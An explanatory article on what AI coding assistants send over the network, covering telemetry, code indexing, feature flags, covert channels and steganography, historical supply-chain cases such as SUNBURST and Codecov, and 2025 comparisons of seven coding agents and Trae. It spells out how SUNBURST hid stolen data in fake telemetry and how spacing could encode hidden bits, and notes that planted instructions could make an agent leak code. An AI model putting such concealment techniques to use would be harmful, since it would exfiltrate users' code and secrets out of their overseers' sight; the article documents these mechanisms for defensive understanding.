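# Hidden network calls from AI coding tools, and when telemetry becomes data exfiltration

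## What leaves a developer's machine, and how

A coding assistant is an AI product that helps people write software. Some only complete the line a programmer is typing. Others, called coding agents, read files, edit them and run commands by themselves. Most of the well-known products combine a client, which runs on the developer's machine in a terminal or an editor, with a language model, which runs on a vendor's servers. The model needs some of the developer's source code to help, so the client reads that code and sends it to the servers in normal operation. The client may also send data the developer did not want collected, sometimes to the same host.

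Telemetry is data a program sends its maker about how people use it or how it fails. Exfiltration is moving data off a machine without permission from the person or organisation entitled to give it. The boundary between the two became actively disputed in 2026, after disclosures about the coding agents Claude Code, Grok Build and ZCode and about Windows 11. Judging those cases requires some knowledge of what such tools send when they work as designed.

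### Four origins of an outbound call

A model API (application programming interface) is a server that receives a message and returns one. It does not open connections on the developer's machine. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model returns a structured request, and other software carries it out. An outbound call from the machine can start in four places.

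1. The client's own code, which the vendor wrote. It sends the model requests, reports usage and checks for updates.
2. A command the model asks the client to run, such as a `git push` or a file download.
3. Software the model has written or installed. A new test suite may contact a payment provider's test server, and a freshly installed package may have telemetry of its own.
4. An extension to the tool, or a library the client depends on. Many agents accept MCP servers, add-on programs that give the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

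The vendor is directly responsible only for the client's own code and the libraries it chose to build in, and its safeguards may cover only those too. For example, OpenAI's Codex restricts the shell commands it runs for the model, but *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that this restriction does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that a Claude Code plugin may add executables and start background processes once the user enables it.

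GitHub puts a firewall around the commands its Copilot coding agent runs. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* explains that surprising behaviour, or malicious instructions planted where the agent will read them, could leak code. When the firewall blocks a call, GitHub reports the address and the command that tried to reach it. An ordinary firewall log gives only the address, so developers have to guess where the call came from. However, GitHub's *Customize the firewall* lists many destinations that stay open by default, including the package registries of a dozen programming languages, because the agent can do little without installing dependencies.

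Some calls never touch the developer's network. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The developer's machine sends one model request, and any searches that follow go out from those servers.

### One request, from prompt to patch

Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes what the command-line version of Codex does after a developer types a request such as "fix this failing test". Other coding agents work in much the same way.

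The client first assembles a model request, whose body is structured text with three main fields. The `instructions` field holds general directions for the model, normally from a file that ships with the client. The `tools` field lists the operations the model can request, including any the user has added. The `input` field holds the conversation. Before the developer's message, Codex inserts a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder and command shell. In Bolin's example the folder is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, so the request discloses a username and a project name before the model requests any files.

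The client encrypts this and sends it. The server runs the model and streams back a reply, in this case a command to run the tests. The client runs them locally, then sends a second request containing everything in the first, the model's reply and the test output. Failing tests tend to print file paths and the lines of code around the failure, so those leave the machine too. Next the model returns a command to read the test file, then one to read the module under test. The client reads each file and includes its full text in the following request. The model then proposes an edit, and the client applies it and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no command.

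As Bolin describes it, that loop treats a password like any other line of text. If the test needs a database and the model opens the configuration file containing the database password, the password goes into the next request. It also goes into every later request, because the client resends the history each time. Anthropic describes the same default for its model API, where the server keeps no conversation between requests and the client supplies all of it.

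Traffic volume is a poor measure of disclosure because the client resends earlier material with each request. If each of ten requests adds 10 kilobytes of new material, the client sends 10 kilobytes, then 20, then 30, for a total of 550, but only 100 kilobytes of distinct material leave the machine. Codex shortens the history once it passes a limit, so requests in real sessions do not grow indefinitely. A few megabytes of outgoing traffic during an afternoon's work does not by itself show that the tool copied the repository.

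Other products send code earlier and more often. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese edition of the code editor's security page, Cursor sends a request on every keystroke for autocomplete and may send others in the background to gather context or look for bugs. A typical request includes recently viewed files, the conversation, and code fragments that Cursor selects as relevant. This data goes first to Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt, and then to the company that runs the model, even if developers supply their own OpenAI key. Cursor may also send background or summarising work to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, regardless of which model the developer picked, under agreements that those companies won't keep the data after answering. Someone monitoring the developer's network would see only the traffic to Cursor's servers.

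### The rest of the traffic

A coding tool also makes network calls unrelated to answering a prompt. *Intercepting Claude Code CLI for Fun and More Fun*, a draft by a writer with a security background, describes the traffic a decrypting proxy captured when the writer started Claude Code and typed nothing. The client checked for a new version, contacted GitHub, apparently about official plugins, and sent usage data to Datadog, a monitoring company. The only personal detail the writer noticed in that data was the name of the terminal program. This was one person's brief look at one version, but it covers actual traffic, while most of what follows comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products.

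Usage events and error reports are ordinary telemetry. According to Soldani, who checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, Claude Code's usage metrics cover latency, reliability and patterns of use, and exclude code, prompts and file paths. Its error reports contain messages and stack traces (lists of the functions running when the failure occurred), and the client removes known secret patterns, file paths and email addresses before sending them. Pattern matching can only catch secrets in formats that someone anticipated.

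A developer who runs Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code, and can add up to seven days of the project's sessions. Anthropic keeps this data for five years. After its satisfaction survey, the client may also show a prompt to upload the session transcript. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the client uploads the transcript only if the developer chooses "Yes", and it removes known key and token patterns but leaves source code unredacted.

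Code indexing uploads files even if no prompt has involved them. Cursor turns it on by default so that the model can search a project by meaning. The client computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every file, then computes each folder's hash from the hashes inside it, forming a Merkle tree. Every ten minutes, it compares this tree with the server's copy to find the branches that differ, and uploads only the changed files. Stribling writes in *Securely indexing large codebases* that the process uploads every file when a codebase is new to Cursor, though a newcomer can skip most of the work if a colleague has already indexed the codebase. Cursor does not upload files that the project's ignore lists exclude.

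Cursor's servers split the files into pieces and convert each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cursor says it stores the embeddings but no readable code for users in privacy mode. It acknowledges that researchers have sometimes reconstructed text from embeddings, and that an intruder in its database could learn something about the indexed code. Cursor also takes commit identifiers and obscured file names from the project's Git history, but no commit messages or file contents.

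A workspace snapshot copies the whole project. Cloud sessions need one. When a developer runs Claude Code on the web, Anthropic clones the repository into a virtual machine, and its servers can fetch that copy directly from a code host such as GitHub. A client can also package the local copy and upload it, for instance as a git bundle, a single file that holds a repository's tracked files and their history. The loop Bolin describes doesn't need such a copy for a one-line repair on the developer's own machine.

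Server-side flags send out little data themselves, but they can change what else a tool sends. A flag is a setting the vendor changes remotely to alter how the installed client behaves, so the same version of a tool can behave differently on two machines, or on one machine from one week to another. In Claude Code, turning telemetry off also stops the client fetching flags, which disables features that depend on them. *Claude Code Prompt Caching* reports that this also cost money, because without flags the vendor's servers kept a conversation ready for reuse for five minutes instead of a possible hour. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a switch that stops the flags but leaves telemetry running. The switch does not let developers keep flags while turning telemetry off.

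| Traffic | Data it can carry | Usual destination | Does the tool work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Prompts, file contents, paths, command output, any secret among them | The model's vendor or host, sometimes through the tool maker's servers | No, unless the model runs locally |
| Usage events | Timings, features used, software versions, identifiers | The tool maker or an analytics company | Yes, though linked features may stop |
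| Error reports | Error messages, stack traces, anything redaction misses | The tool maker or an error-tracking company | Yes |
| Feedback uploads | Whole conversations, including code | The tool maker | Yes |
| Code indexing | Every file not on an ignore list, hashes, commit identifiers | The tool maker's servers and a database supplier | Yes, with weaker search |
| Workspace snapshots | All tracked files, possibly their full history | The tool maker's cloud | Yes for local work, no for cloud sessions |
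| Update checks | Software version, operating system, network address | A download host | Yes, but the client grows out of date |
| Server-side flags | Identifiers and version going out, settings coming back | The tool maker or an experiment service | Yes, on built-in defaults and with some features missing |

Some traffic fits none of these rows. For example, before Claude Code retrieves a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. This check runs even when the developer uses a model hosted by Amazon or Google. The general switch for "nonessential" traffic does not turn it off, but a separate setting does.

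How well a firewall can separate these classes depends on the vendor. GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* lists separate addresses for code suggestions, client telemetry and experiments, so an administrator can block one and keep the others. Anthropic's main API host receives model requests and the hostname checks. According to Anthropic's Claude Desktop documentation, it also receives Claude Code's usage telemetry, so blocking the host to stop the telemetry would also cut off the model.

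### What encryption hides, and from whom

Nearly all of this traffic uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The server proves its identity with a certificate, the two ends agree on a temporary key, and everything they send after that is encrypted. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or the internet provider, can see which host the machine contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent, but not the content. The vendor's software decrypts the content on the server and reads all of it.

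Like the stranger, a machine's owner who records its network traffic gets only encrypted data, because the keys are in the client's memory. Reading it takes an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between client and server, decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the client trusts the proxy's certificate. Companies already inspect their staff's traffic this way, and Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* confirms that Claude Code works with such proxies once the operating system trusts their root certificate.

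An intercepting proxy removes only the connection's encryption. If a client encrypts a file before putting it in the request, the proxy shows an unreadable block. Such blocks can be harmless. For example, Codex requests include encrypted passages of the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's server produced and the client sends back.

### Covert channels

The worry that a program might pass its user's data to its maker is much older than AI coding tools. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a service written by somebody else, and asked how to stop the service from sending the customer's data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

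Lampson described three kinds of channels through which a service can leak information. Storage channels are files and similar places that the service can write to and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels carry information the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill, and a dishonest service could encode a few extra bits in the amount. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". In Lampson's example, the service varies its load on the computer, and another program reads the message from the changes in speed. Later writers use the term more broadly for any path that carries information without anyone intending it or without anyone being able to see it.

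Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. A coding assistant with a remote model could not run under it, since it has to contact its maker's servers. Lampson proposed instead that the customer determine everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels. In coding tools, however, the client or the vendor's server composes the model request, and the developer supplies one sentence of it. Most of the disputed traffic in these tools does not need a covert channel in Lampson's sense, because an ordinary encrypted request can hold an entire repository.

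Steganography hides a message inside content that looks ordinary, which makes it well suited to a legitimate channel. Unlike encryption, it conceals the message's existence. For example, a client could put either one or two spaces after each full stop in the instructions it sends. Each choice carries one bit, so twenty sentences are enough to distinguish more than a million users. A developer who intercepted the request could read every word without noticing the hidden message.

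## 2015 to 2024: Development tools that called home before and after Copilot

Compilers, build scripts and monitoring software made hidden network calls long before coding assistants existed. These older tools did most of their work locally and rarely needed to send source code elsewhere. In the cases from 2015 to 2021, data left anyway, or developers came to fear that it would. GitHub Copilot then sent source code over the network as part of its normal operation.

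### Code added by the compiler

Xcode is Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps. In 2015 its installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and Apple's servers could be slow to reach from China, so some developers there downloaded it elsewhere. *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, a report by Palo Alto Networks, traced links on Chinese programming forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks found extra files in all the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 that it checked.

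Building an app ends with a step called linking, which joins the developer's compiled code to ready-made components. One of these is CoreServices, a set of basic functions that almost every complex iPhone app needs. The attackers put a malicious file with that name in a folder Xcode searches. They also changed the linker's settings to include the file every time, according to Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* (2015). Developers could not find the malware by checking their own source code, because it was added during linking. Xcode's interface didn't show the change either, but the build logs did.

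When someone opened an infected app, the added code collected the app's name, the device's name, type and identifier, the language and country, and the network type. It encrypted this data and uploaded it to servers with names such as "crash-analytics" and "icloud-diagnostics". App makers often collect much the same data on purpose. Apple's reviewers let infected apps into the App Store, which Palo Alto Networks attributed to the code's fairly mild behaviour.

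According to Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, internal Apple emails made public in a later lawsuit show that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps. Apple said in 2015 that it knew of no malicious use. However, the servers could also send commands back, for example to open a web address or display an alert. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its first claim that the malware could phish for passwords, but noted that changing a few lines of code would make it possible. The encryption key was easy to extract from the code, so a stranger on the same network could also have issued commands, even after Amazon shut down the malware's servers on its cloud.

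The C++ compiler in Visual Studio 2015, Microsoft's development suite, added reporting code to the programs developers built with it. In 2016 a Reddit user called sammiesdog compiled a nearly empty program and found calls to functions with "telemetry" in their names. The user could find no documentation for them, according to Slashdot's *Visual Studio 2015 C++ Compiler Secretly Inserts Telemetry Code Into Binaries*. InfoQ's *Reviewing Microsoft's Automatic Insertion of Telemetry into C++ Binaries* (2016) reproduced the finding on Windows 7 and Windows 10, in both test and release builds.

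The calls triggered an event in Event Tracing for Windows, a logging system on the local machine. Steve Carroll, who managed Visual C++ development, said that, when turned on, the logging recorded timestamps and the components the program loaded. Microsoft could interpret such a log only if the customer also handed over symbol files, which link a compiled program back to its source code. Carroll added that no customer had yet gone through the whole procedure. Neither InfoQ's test nor Carroll's explanation gives evidence that data left a machine.

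Carroll called the intent "benign", apologised for leaving the relevant source code out of the release, and promised to remove the calls in the next update. Until then, developers could remove them with a linker option. *Visual Studio compiler inserts telemetry into compiled code without users knowledge*, a forum thread started by welch, includes his reply and the reactions to it. Welch asked whether Microsoft would have removed the calls if nobody had found them. Another member pointed out that software companies would have been shipping monitoring code to their customers without knowing what it recorded. One participant didn't see why people were concerned, since many programs send performance data to their makers.

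That last point is fair about privacy, because a local log that nobody reads discloses nothing. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about authority, because developers put their names to programs containing code that they had not chosen and that Microsoft had not told them about.

### Theft disguised as routine uploads

SolarWinds makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor their computer systems. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) revealed that attackers had put a backdoor into Orion's updates that year. SolarWinds had signed the altered component with its own certificate, so the update looked authentic. According to Palo Alto Networks, the company told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 of its more than 300,000 customers were running the altered version.

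The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, stayed inactive for up to two weeks. It then checked for security tools and waited for commands to list files, run programs or profile the machine. To send the results out, it imitated the Orion Improvement Program, the protocol SolarWinds used for legitimate reports from its software. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, reconstructed the method:

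1. The malware compressed and scrambled the stolen output, then cut it into pieces of random length.
2. It created a report with a user identifier, a session identifier and a list of steps. Each step had a timestamp, an event name, a duration, a success flag and a message.
3. It put the pieces into the message fields of some steps and random data into the others.
4. It marked the real pieces with one binary digit of the timestamp. A timestamp ending in binary 10 or 11 meant that the message was real, and one ending in 00 or 01 meant that the server should discard it.

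This is the kind of steganography described earlier, using a format that administrators had reason to expect. An intercepting proxy could have decrypted the connection because the malware didn't check the server's certificate. Anyone reading the decrypted traffic would have found sensible field names but unintelligible messages. The malware sent results larger than 10,000 bytes without the fake report.

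The destination of the reports was harder to disguise because they went to third-party servers. A firewall that let Orion contact only SolarWinds' own addresses would have blocked them, but that defence fails when the vendor itself collects the data.

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Customers ran its Bash Uploader, a short script, inside their build systems and gave it permission to upload the results. Many build systems downloaded a fresh copy of the script from Codecov for each run. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a storage key in a software image Codecov had published and used the key to replace the script at its source.

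Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) includes the single line that the attacker added. The line sent the address of the project's repository and every environment variable to an outside server. Environment variables are named values that a system passes to the programs it runs, and build systems commonly use them for passwords and access keys. The attacker could use the repository address to identify which project the stolen keys belonged to. The command ran silently and timed out after half a second, and if it failed, the build continued as usual.

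The alterations began on 31 January 2021 and Codecov discovered them on 1 April, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The malicious version was available during 108 windows in those two months. A customer found it by comparing the script's checksum, a hash of the file, with the one on GitHub. Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented this check.

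The same check would have done little to protect Orion's customers, because SolarWinds itself had signed and published the altered file. A checksum or signature can confirm that a file is the one its maker released, but not that the file is harmless.

### Go's public counters

In February 2023 Russ Cox, the Google engineer leading development of the Go programming language, proposed collecting telemetry from Go's toolchain, meaning the compiler and related programs. Go's developers argued about the telemetry before anyone had built it. Cox argued that without it, maintainers had trouble learning which features people used and what was breaking, because bug reports and surveys missed too much.

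In Cox's design, the tools count events and keep the totals on the developer's machine. *Go Telemetry*, the Go team's documentation for the finished system, gives the example of a developer who opens Go's editor helper eight times in a week from VS Code and five times from Neovim. The tools store two counter names and their totals. Another kind of counter records which of the toolchain's own functions were running when it crashed, without the names or contents of the user's files. About once a week, the tools combine the counts into a report. An upload can include only counters that the Go team has approved after a public proposal, and the team publishes the data it receives.

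Cox also planned to collect only a sample of the reports. Suppose the team wants to know what share of installations use some feature, to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. The usual formula for the number of reports needed is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here z is 2.576 for 99% confidence, e is the margin of error, 0.01, and p is the true share. The worst case, p = 0.5, requires 6.64 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 16,600 reports. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) uses a rounder figure of 16,000. The formula omits the total number of installations, which hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

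If a million machines took part, each would need to report in only 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. If 100,000 took part, each would need to report in 16% of weeks, or about once every six weeks. Asking permission therefore means that fewer people take part and each participant's machine has to report more often.

The original plan turned uploading on by default. In *Go and telemetry*, a post in a Google Groups discussion, the designer reasoned that most people never change default settings. The designer wanted a system that the vast majority would leave on if somebody spent half an hour explaining it. Critics replied that the team should ask for consent rather than predict it. The developer Louis Thibault accused the Go team of ignoring "the principle of affirmative consent", according to The Register's *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default* (2023). Some critics distrusted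 Google regardless of the design, and others feared that decent telemetry in Go would make worse telemetry elsewhere seem normal. A participant in *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, the discussion on GitHub, doubted that collection by default complied with European data protection law. But Filippo Valsorda, a former Google cryptographer who maintains open-source software, complained that no one had explained how publishing any of this data could do harm.

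Within the month Cox changed the design to opt-in. Several people had said they would happily turn the system on themselves but would turn it off if it was on by default. Cox also worried that an unusual configuration might identify a company in the published records, and that less careful projects would cite Go as a precedent for collecting data by default. Someone suggested collecting far more from each volunteer to make up for the smaller sample, including location and the details of every command. Cox called that indefensible because the team didn't need the information.

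Cox disagreed that adding harmless telemetry to Go would make it easier to add invasive telemetry later. Either way, someone would have to change Go's public source code, where outsiders could see the change. This is a good argument for Go, but a much weaker one for a product whose source is closed or whose vendor can change its behaviour with server-side flags.

The Go team accepted the revised proposal in April 2023. About 100 users turned on uploading after the first release that October, according to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*. By September 2024, after the team began showing a prompt to some VS Code users, about 1,800 were taking part each week. By the formula above, 1,800 reports from a random sample would give a margin of about three percentage points. The participants weren't a random sample, because the early volunteers sent almost no data from Windows and the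 prompt later skewed the sample towards VS Code users. The team still used the reports to find many bugs that users had never reported, since even a crash on a single machine can be informative.

Today the tools keep counts locally by default and upload nothing unless the developer agrees. A separate command turns off the local counting.

### Copilot and source code as input

GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an assistant that used an editor extension to suggest code while a programmer typed. In *Copilot Internals*, the programmer thakkarparth007 took apart version 1.57 of the VS Code extension, rebuilt its compressed code into readable modules and logged the data it sent.

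Each model request contained the path of the open file, the code before the cursor and usually some of the code after it. It could also contain passages from other files. To choose these, the client cut each candidate file into overlapping windows, normally 60 lines long, and scored each window by its Jaccard similarity to the open file. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, if a window has 40 different words, the open file has 60, and 20 appear in both, the score is 20 / 80, or 0.25. The client took the highest-scoring window from each file. GitHub's experiment system controlled some of these settings.

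In one captured request, sent while the programmer was editing a small web application, the client included a passage from a neighbouring file that loads an OpenAI access key. The request disclosed the name of the file containing the key, but not the key itself.

Copilot's telemetry also contained source code. After a programmer accepted a suggestion, the client checked at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes whether the text was still there, allowing for edits. Thirty seconds after the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, the client also captured the surrounding code. It paired the request it would have sent at that point with the code that was now there. The telemetry also identified the project's GitHub repository. thakkarparth007 suspected that GitHub used the pairs of requests and code to train its models, but called this speculation.

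GitHub let users opt out of having their snippets used for "product improvement". In versions 1.57 and 1.65, opting out stopped the extension from sending captured snippets in telemetry. thakkarparth007 confirmed this by reading the code and logging telemetry just before the client sent it. The setting did not cover model requests. If users pointed the extension at a model on their own server, their model requests no longer went to GitHub, but the extension could still send snippets there in telemetry unless they had opted out.

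With older tools, a developer who found source code in outgoing traffic had good reason to suspect a fault or a theft, but Copilot sent code as part of its normal operation. The developer now had to find out which code had left, whether the task needed it, and what the recipient did with it. Watching the network can settle only the first of these. Go's rule of keeping users' file names and contents out of its reports could still work for a coding assistant's telemetry, but not for its model requests.

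The client later became easier to inspect. Willison (2025) could read the prompts of Copilot Chat, the conversational version, directly in its source files. Microsoft (2025) described one main request carrying the prompt and context from the developer's workspace, with telemetry in separate requests, and noted that a company could route the traffic through its own proxy. These accounts describe how data travels, but neither they nor an opt-out that worked in two early versions can establish Copilot's current policy on keeping code or training on it. To learn that, developers need to check GitHub's current terms and their own account settings.

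## 2025: The first comparisons of what coding agents send

thakkarparth007 had inspected a single extension, which couldn't show whether Copilot was unusual. In the summer of 2025 Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, gave seven coding assistants the same work and read the traffic each of them produced.

Pye did the research at Chaser Systems, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells DiscrimiNAT, a firewall that filters outgoing connections from cloud servers by hostname. The study recommends controls of this kind. However, Pye published the software versions, settings, prompts and sample requests, so another developer could repeat most of the work.

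### Seven assistants and one small game

The assistants Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code run in a terminal. Junie and Copilot are plugins, which Pye used in the editors PyCharm and VS Code. Zed and Cursor are editors with an agent built in.

Pye ran each assistant in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through mitmproxy, an intercepting proxy. Some components ignored the editors' proxy settings, so relying on those settings would have been easier but would have missed some traffic. The assistant was the only program in its sandbox, so none of the captured traffic came from a browser or another application. Getting each tool to trust the proxy's certificate took a lot of trial and error.

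Every run started from a clean copy of a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. Pye had the assistant explore the project, tried autocomplete in the tools that offered it, and asked for a leaderboard that stored scores in a local database. The database password was in a configuration file. The assistant then had to commit and push the code, run the tests, and upload the report to a public file-sharing site. Finally, Pye asked it to identify the user's Amazon cloud account and to print the Amazon credentials file, which was outside the project folder.

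Where possible, Pye did this with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its hosts blocked at the proxy.

| Tool | Main host for model requests | Telemetry hosts | Telemetry when on | Telemetry when off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junie | api.jetbrains.ai | analytics.services.jetbrains.com | 6 requests, several over 20 KB | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | generativelanguage.googleapis.com | play.googleapis.com | 8 requests | None reported |
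| Codex CLI | api.openai.com | None | A session ID and version number in the model requests | No setting found |
| Claude Code | api.anthropic.com | statsig.anthropic.com and a Sentry host | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | None reported |
| Zed | cloud.zed.dev | api.zed.dev | About 5 requests | One request if the user opts out during first start |
| Copilot | api.individual.githubcopilot.com | Four GitHub and Microsoft hosts | About 260 requests | Some requests to three of the hosts |
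| Cursor | api2.cursor.sh | api2.cursor.sh, api3.cursor.sh, cursor.com and a Microsoft host | Many small reports, no total given | No setting found; same reports in Privacy Mode |

The study is better evidence about destinations and content than about volume. Pye's data totals include both requests and responses, so they don't measure uploads alone. The tools also ran different models, and Pye generally reported one run for each setting.

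### Differences between the tools

All seven tools sent the conversation so far with their model requests, though Cursor's requests were hard to follow. Zed's requests grew from about 50 KB to more than 200 KB over a run, and most of Claude Code's were between 200 and 300 KB. The tools differed more in the code they added without a tool call from the model. Junie included the current file, the paths of recently viewed files and all the changes made in the session. Gemini CLI sent the project's file structure, but sent code only after the model made a tool call to read a file. For autocomplete, Zed sent the whole open file every few characters the user typed.

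Some of the code and commands went to models Pye hadn't chosen. Junie used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to summarise its steps, although Pye had selected Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Code sent commands and their output to a smaller Claude model, for example to work out which files a command had read.

The telemetry was mostly event names, timings and identifiers. Claude Code sent the user's account and organisation identifiers and subscription type. Copilot reported how long a suggestion stayed on screen and the intervals between keystrokes. Cursor sent file paths, one of which started at the user's home folder and so contained the username. None of the readable telemetry Pye published contains source code.

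Several tools relied on outside analytics services. Claude Code sent usage events to Statsig and error reports to Sentry, and Anthropic disclosed both in its August 2025 documentation. Cursor also used Statsig. Both products sent their Statsig traffic to an address on the vendor's own domain, so a firewall rule blocking Statsig's domains would have missed it. Cursor sent events to a Microsoft telemetry host as well, apparently because it is a modified version of VS Code.

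With telemetry turned off, Copilot still made six requests to two GitHub telemetry hosts. The request bodies were empty, but the headers contained a client identifier and version numbers. Copilot also kept contacting a Microsoft analytics host, and the setting seemed to make no difference there. With telemetry on, that host had received only four requests, containing little more than basic system information. The Microsoft host that had received 180 requests is missing from Pye's list for the opted-out run. The setting appears to have removed most of the telemetry, though a developer who turned it off would reasonably have expected none.

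Junie, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Zed and Copilot remained fully usable with their telemetry hosts blocked. Gemini CLI made more than a hundred extra requests and tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry, but none of it left the machine. Pye guessed that Gemini CLI was retrying failed uploads. An administrator who saw only the attempts might have mistaken them for a large leak.

This division did not work for Cursor, because the hosts that received its telemetry also ran its AI features. A firewall that filters by hostname cannot block the telemetry without also blocking those features, which complicates Chaser's recommendation.

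Cursor was also the only tool whose traffic Pye had serious trouble reading. The proxy removed the TLS encryption, but the messages underneath were in Protobuf, a binary format that identifies fields by number instead of name. Without the maker's definitions, a reader has to guess what most fields mean. Some of the data had a further layer of encoding. Pye could still recognise complete source files in Cursor's uploads, which continued in Privacy Mode. Code indexing, as Cursor describes it, accounts for such uploads, but Pye could not rule out other content in the encoded parts.

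Codex sent the least telemetry of the seven tools, but in the credentials test, it and Zed read the Amazon credentials file without asking for confirmation. Zed did warn that the credentials were now in the chat. Claude Code, Junie and Cursor read the file after Pye approved a command, and Gemini CLI and Copilot refused.

### Trae's telemetry switch

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released the code editor Trae in early 2025. It is built on VS Code and at first offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for free. Most press coverage of Trae's data collection was based on one developer's test that July, but the security company Unit 221B had examined the macOS version in March.

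Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae* reported connections to ByteDance even when nobody was using the editor. The main telemetry host was mon-va.byteoversea.com. Other hosts under byteoversea.com, trae.ai, byteintlapi.com and bytednsdoc.com handled device registration, configuration and server-side flags. Unit 221B says telemetry was uploaded about every 30 seconds, but its published log has five uploads in four minutes, 34 to 86 seconds apart. The requests to trae.ai included a machine identifier that apparently came from the hardware and survived reinstallation, but Junie's identifier changed after a fresh install in Pye's test.

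Unit 221B also saw Trae send complete files, and every edit to them, to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. This traffic therefore passed between parts of Trae on the same machine. Editors need some such channel to give open files to the components that analyse them. Unit 221B acknowledged that it could not tell whether any of this code was then sent to ByteDance, because the outgoing telemetry was compressed or encrypted.

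The July test of Trae's telemetry setting was run by a user called segfault22 on Hacker News and segmentationf4u1t on GitHub, who summarised it in *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*. After segfault22 turned telemetry off, Trae kept sending data to byteoversea.com, and sent batches more often than before. The batches contained hardware details, persistent user and device identifiers, the user's name, time spent in the editor and the types of file in use. Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* also lists obscured file paths. Neither list includes source code.

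According to TechRadar's *ByteDance AI tool Trae caught collecting user data*, Trae made around 500 network calls in seven minutes with telemetry off. They transferred about 26 MB, roughly ten times the telemetry Pye recorded in an entire run of Claude Code. Neowin describes the 26 MB as data sent, while TechRadar calls it data transferred, which could include downloads. Neither outlet says the editor was idle, so the figure shouldn't be treated as part of Unit 221B's finding.

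A Hacker News user called kiitos noticed a possible flaw in segfault22's test. In the screen recording, Trae warned that the new setting required a restart, and segfault22 dismissed the message. segfault22 replied that the result was the same after a restart.

ByteDance told TechRadar that the switch covered only telemetry collected through VS Code, and that other telemetry continued regardless. Restarting would therefore not have stopped that other telemetry. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* reports that the company added a similar explanation beside the switch on 30 July. ByteDance did not explain in its reply why uploads became more frequent, and only segfault22's test supports the claim that they did.

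ByteDance's explanation also changed slightly. Windows Central quoted the company as exempting "other Trae tools" from the switch and asked which ones it meant, but published no answer. A few days later, iHLS's *Privacy Concerns Raised Over ByteDance's New AI Coding Tool* (2025) reported that the switch covered the core platform and some approved extensions but might not affect third-party ones. Only the first explanation includes ByteDance's own components among those that keep reporting.

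segfault22 also corrected the report's claim that the moderators of Trae's chat server had silenced people for mentioning tracking. An automatic filter against cryptocurrency advertising had reacted to the word "tokens".

In *Understanding Trae's Data Practices*, Trae's developers recommend a separate Privacy Mode, which stops telemetry for analytics and product improvement but not for basic functions and performance monitoring. They also confirm that Trae temporarily uploads a project's files for indexing, except those on the user's ignore list. Trae computes embeddings from the uploaded files, then deletes the readable text.

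### How often developers complain

These tests examined eight tools in detail but did not measure how common such problems are among developers. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Impossible to hide secret* by studying Reddit complaints about development environments built around language models. They downloaded posts from January 2023 to March 2026 and used a language model to pick out those that might concern security or privacy. Two of the researchers independently read the 3,801 candidates and agreed on 99.3% of them. The team resolved the rest by discussion and kept 446 posts from 29 forums.

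The researchers then labelled each post with the specific behaviour it described, and grouped similar labels into categories. A post could have several labels. They classed 297 posts as security complaints and 194 as privacy complaints, with 45 in both groups. The figures for network collection are small:

| Label | Share of the 194 privacy posts | Approximate number of posts | Share of all 446 posts |
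|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled telemetry | 3.1% | 6 | 1.3% |
| Cleartext transmission | 1.0% | 2 | 0.4% |

The second label is misleading because it also covers data stored without encryption. Akhond and colleagues' only example is Claude Code keeping a readable record of conversations on the user's own computer, which involves no transmission.

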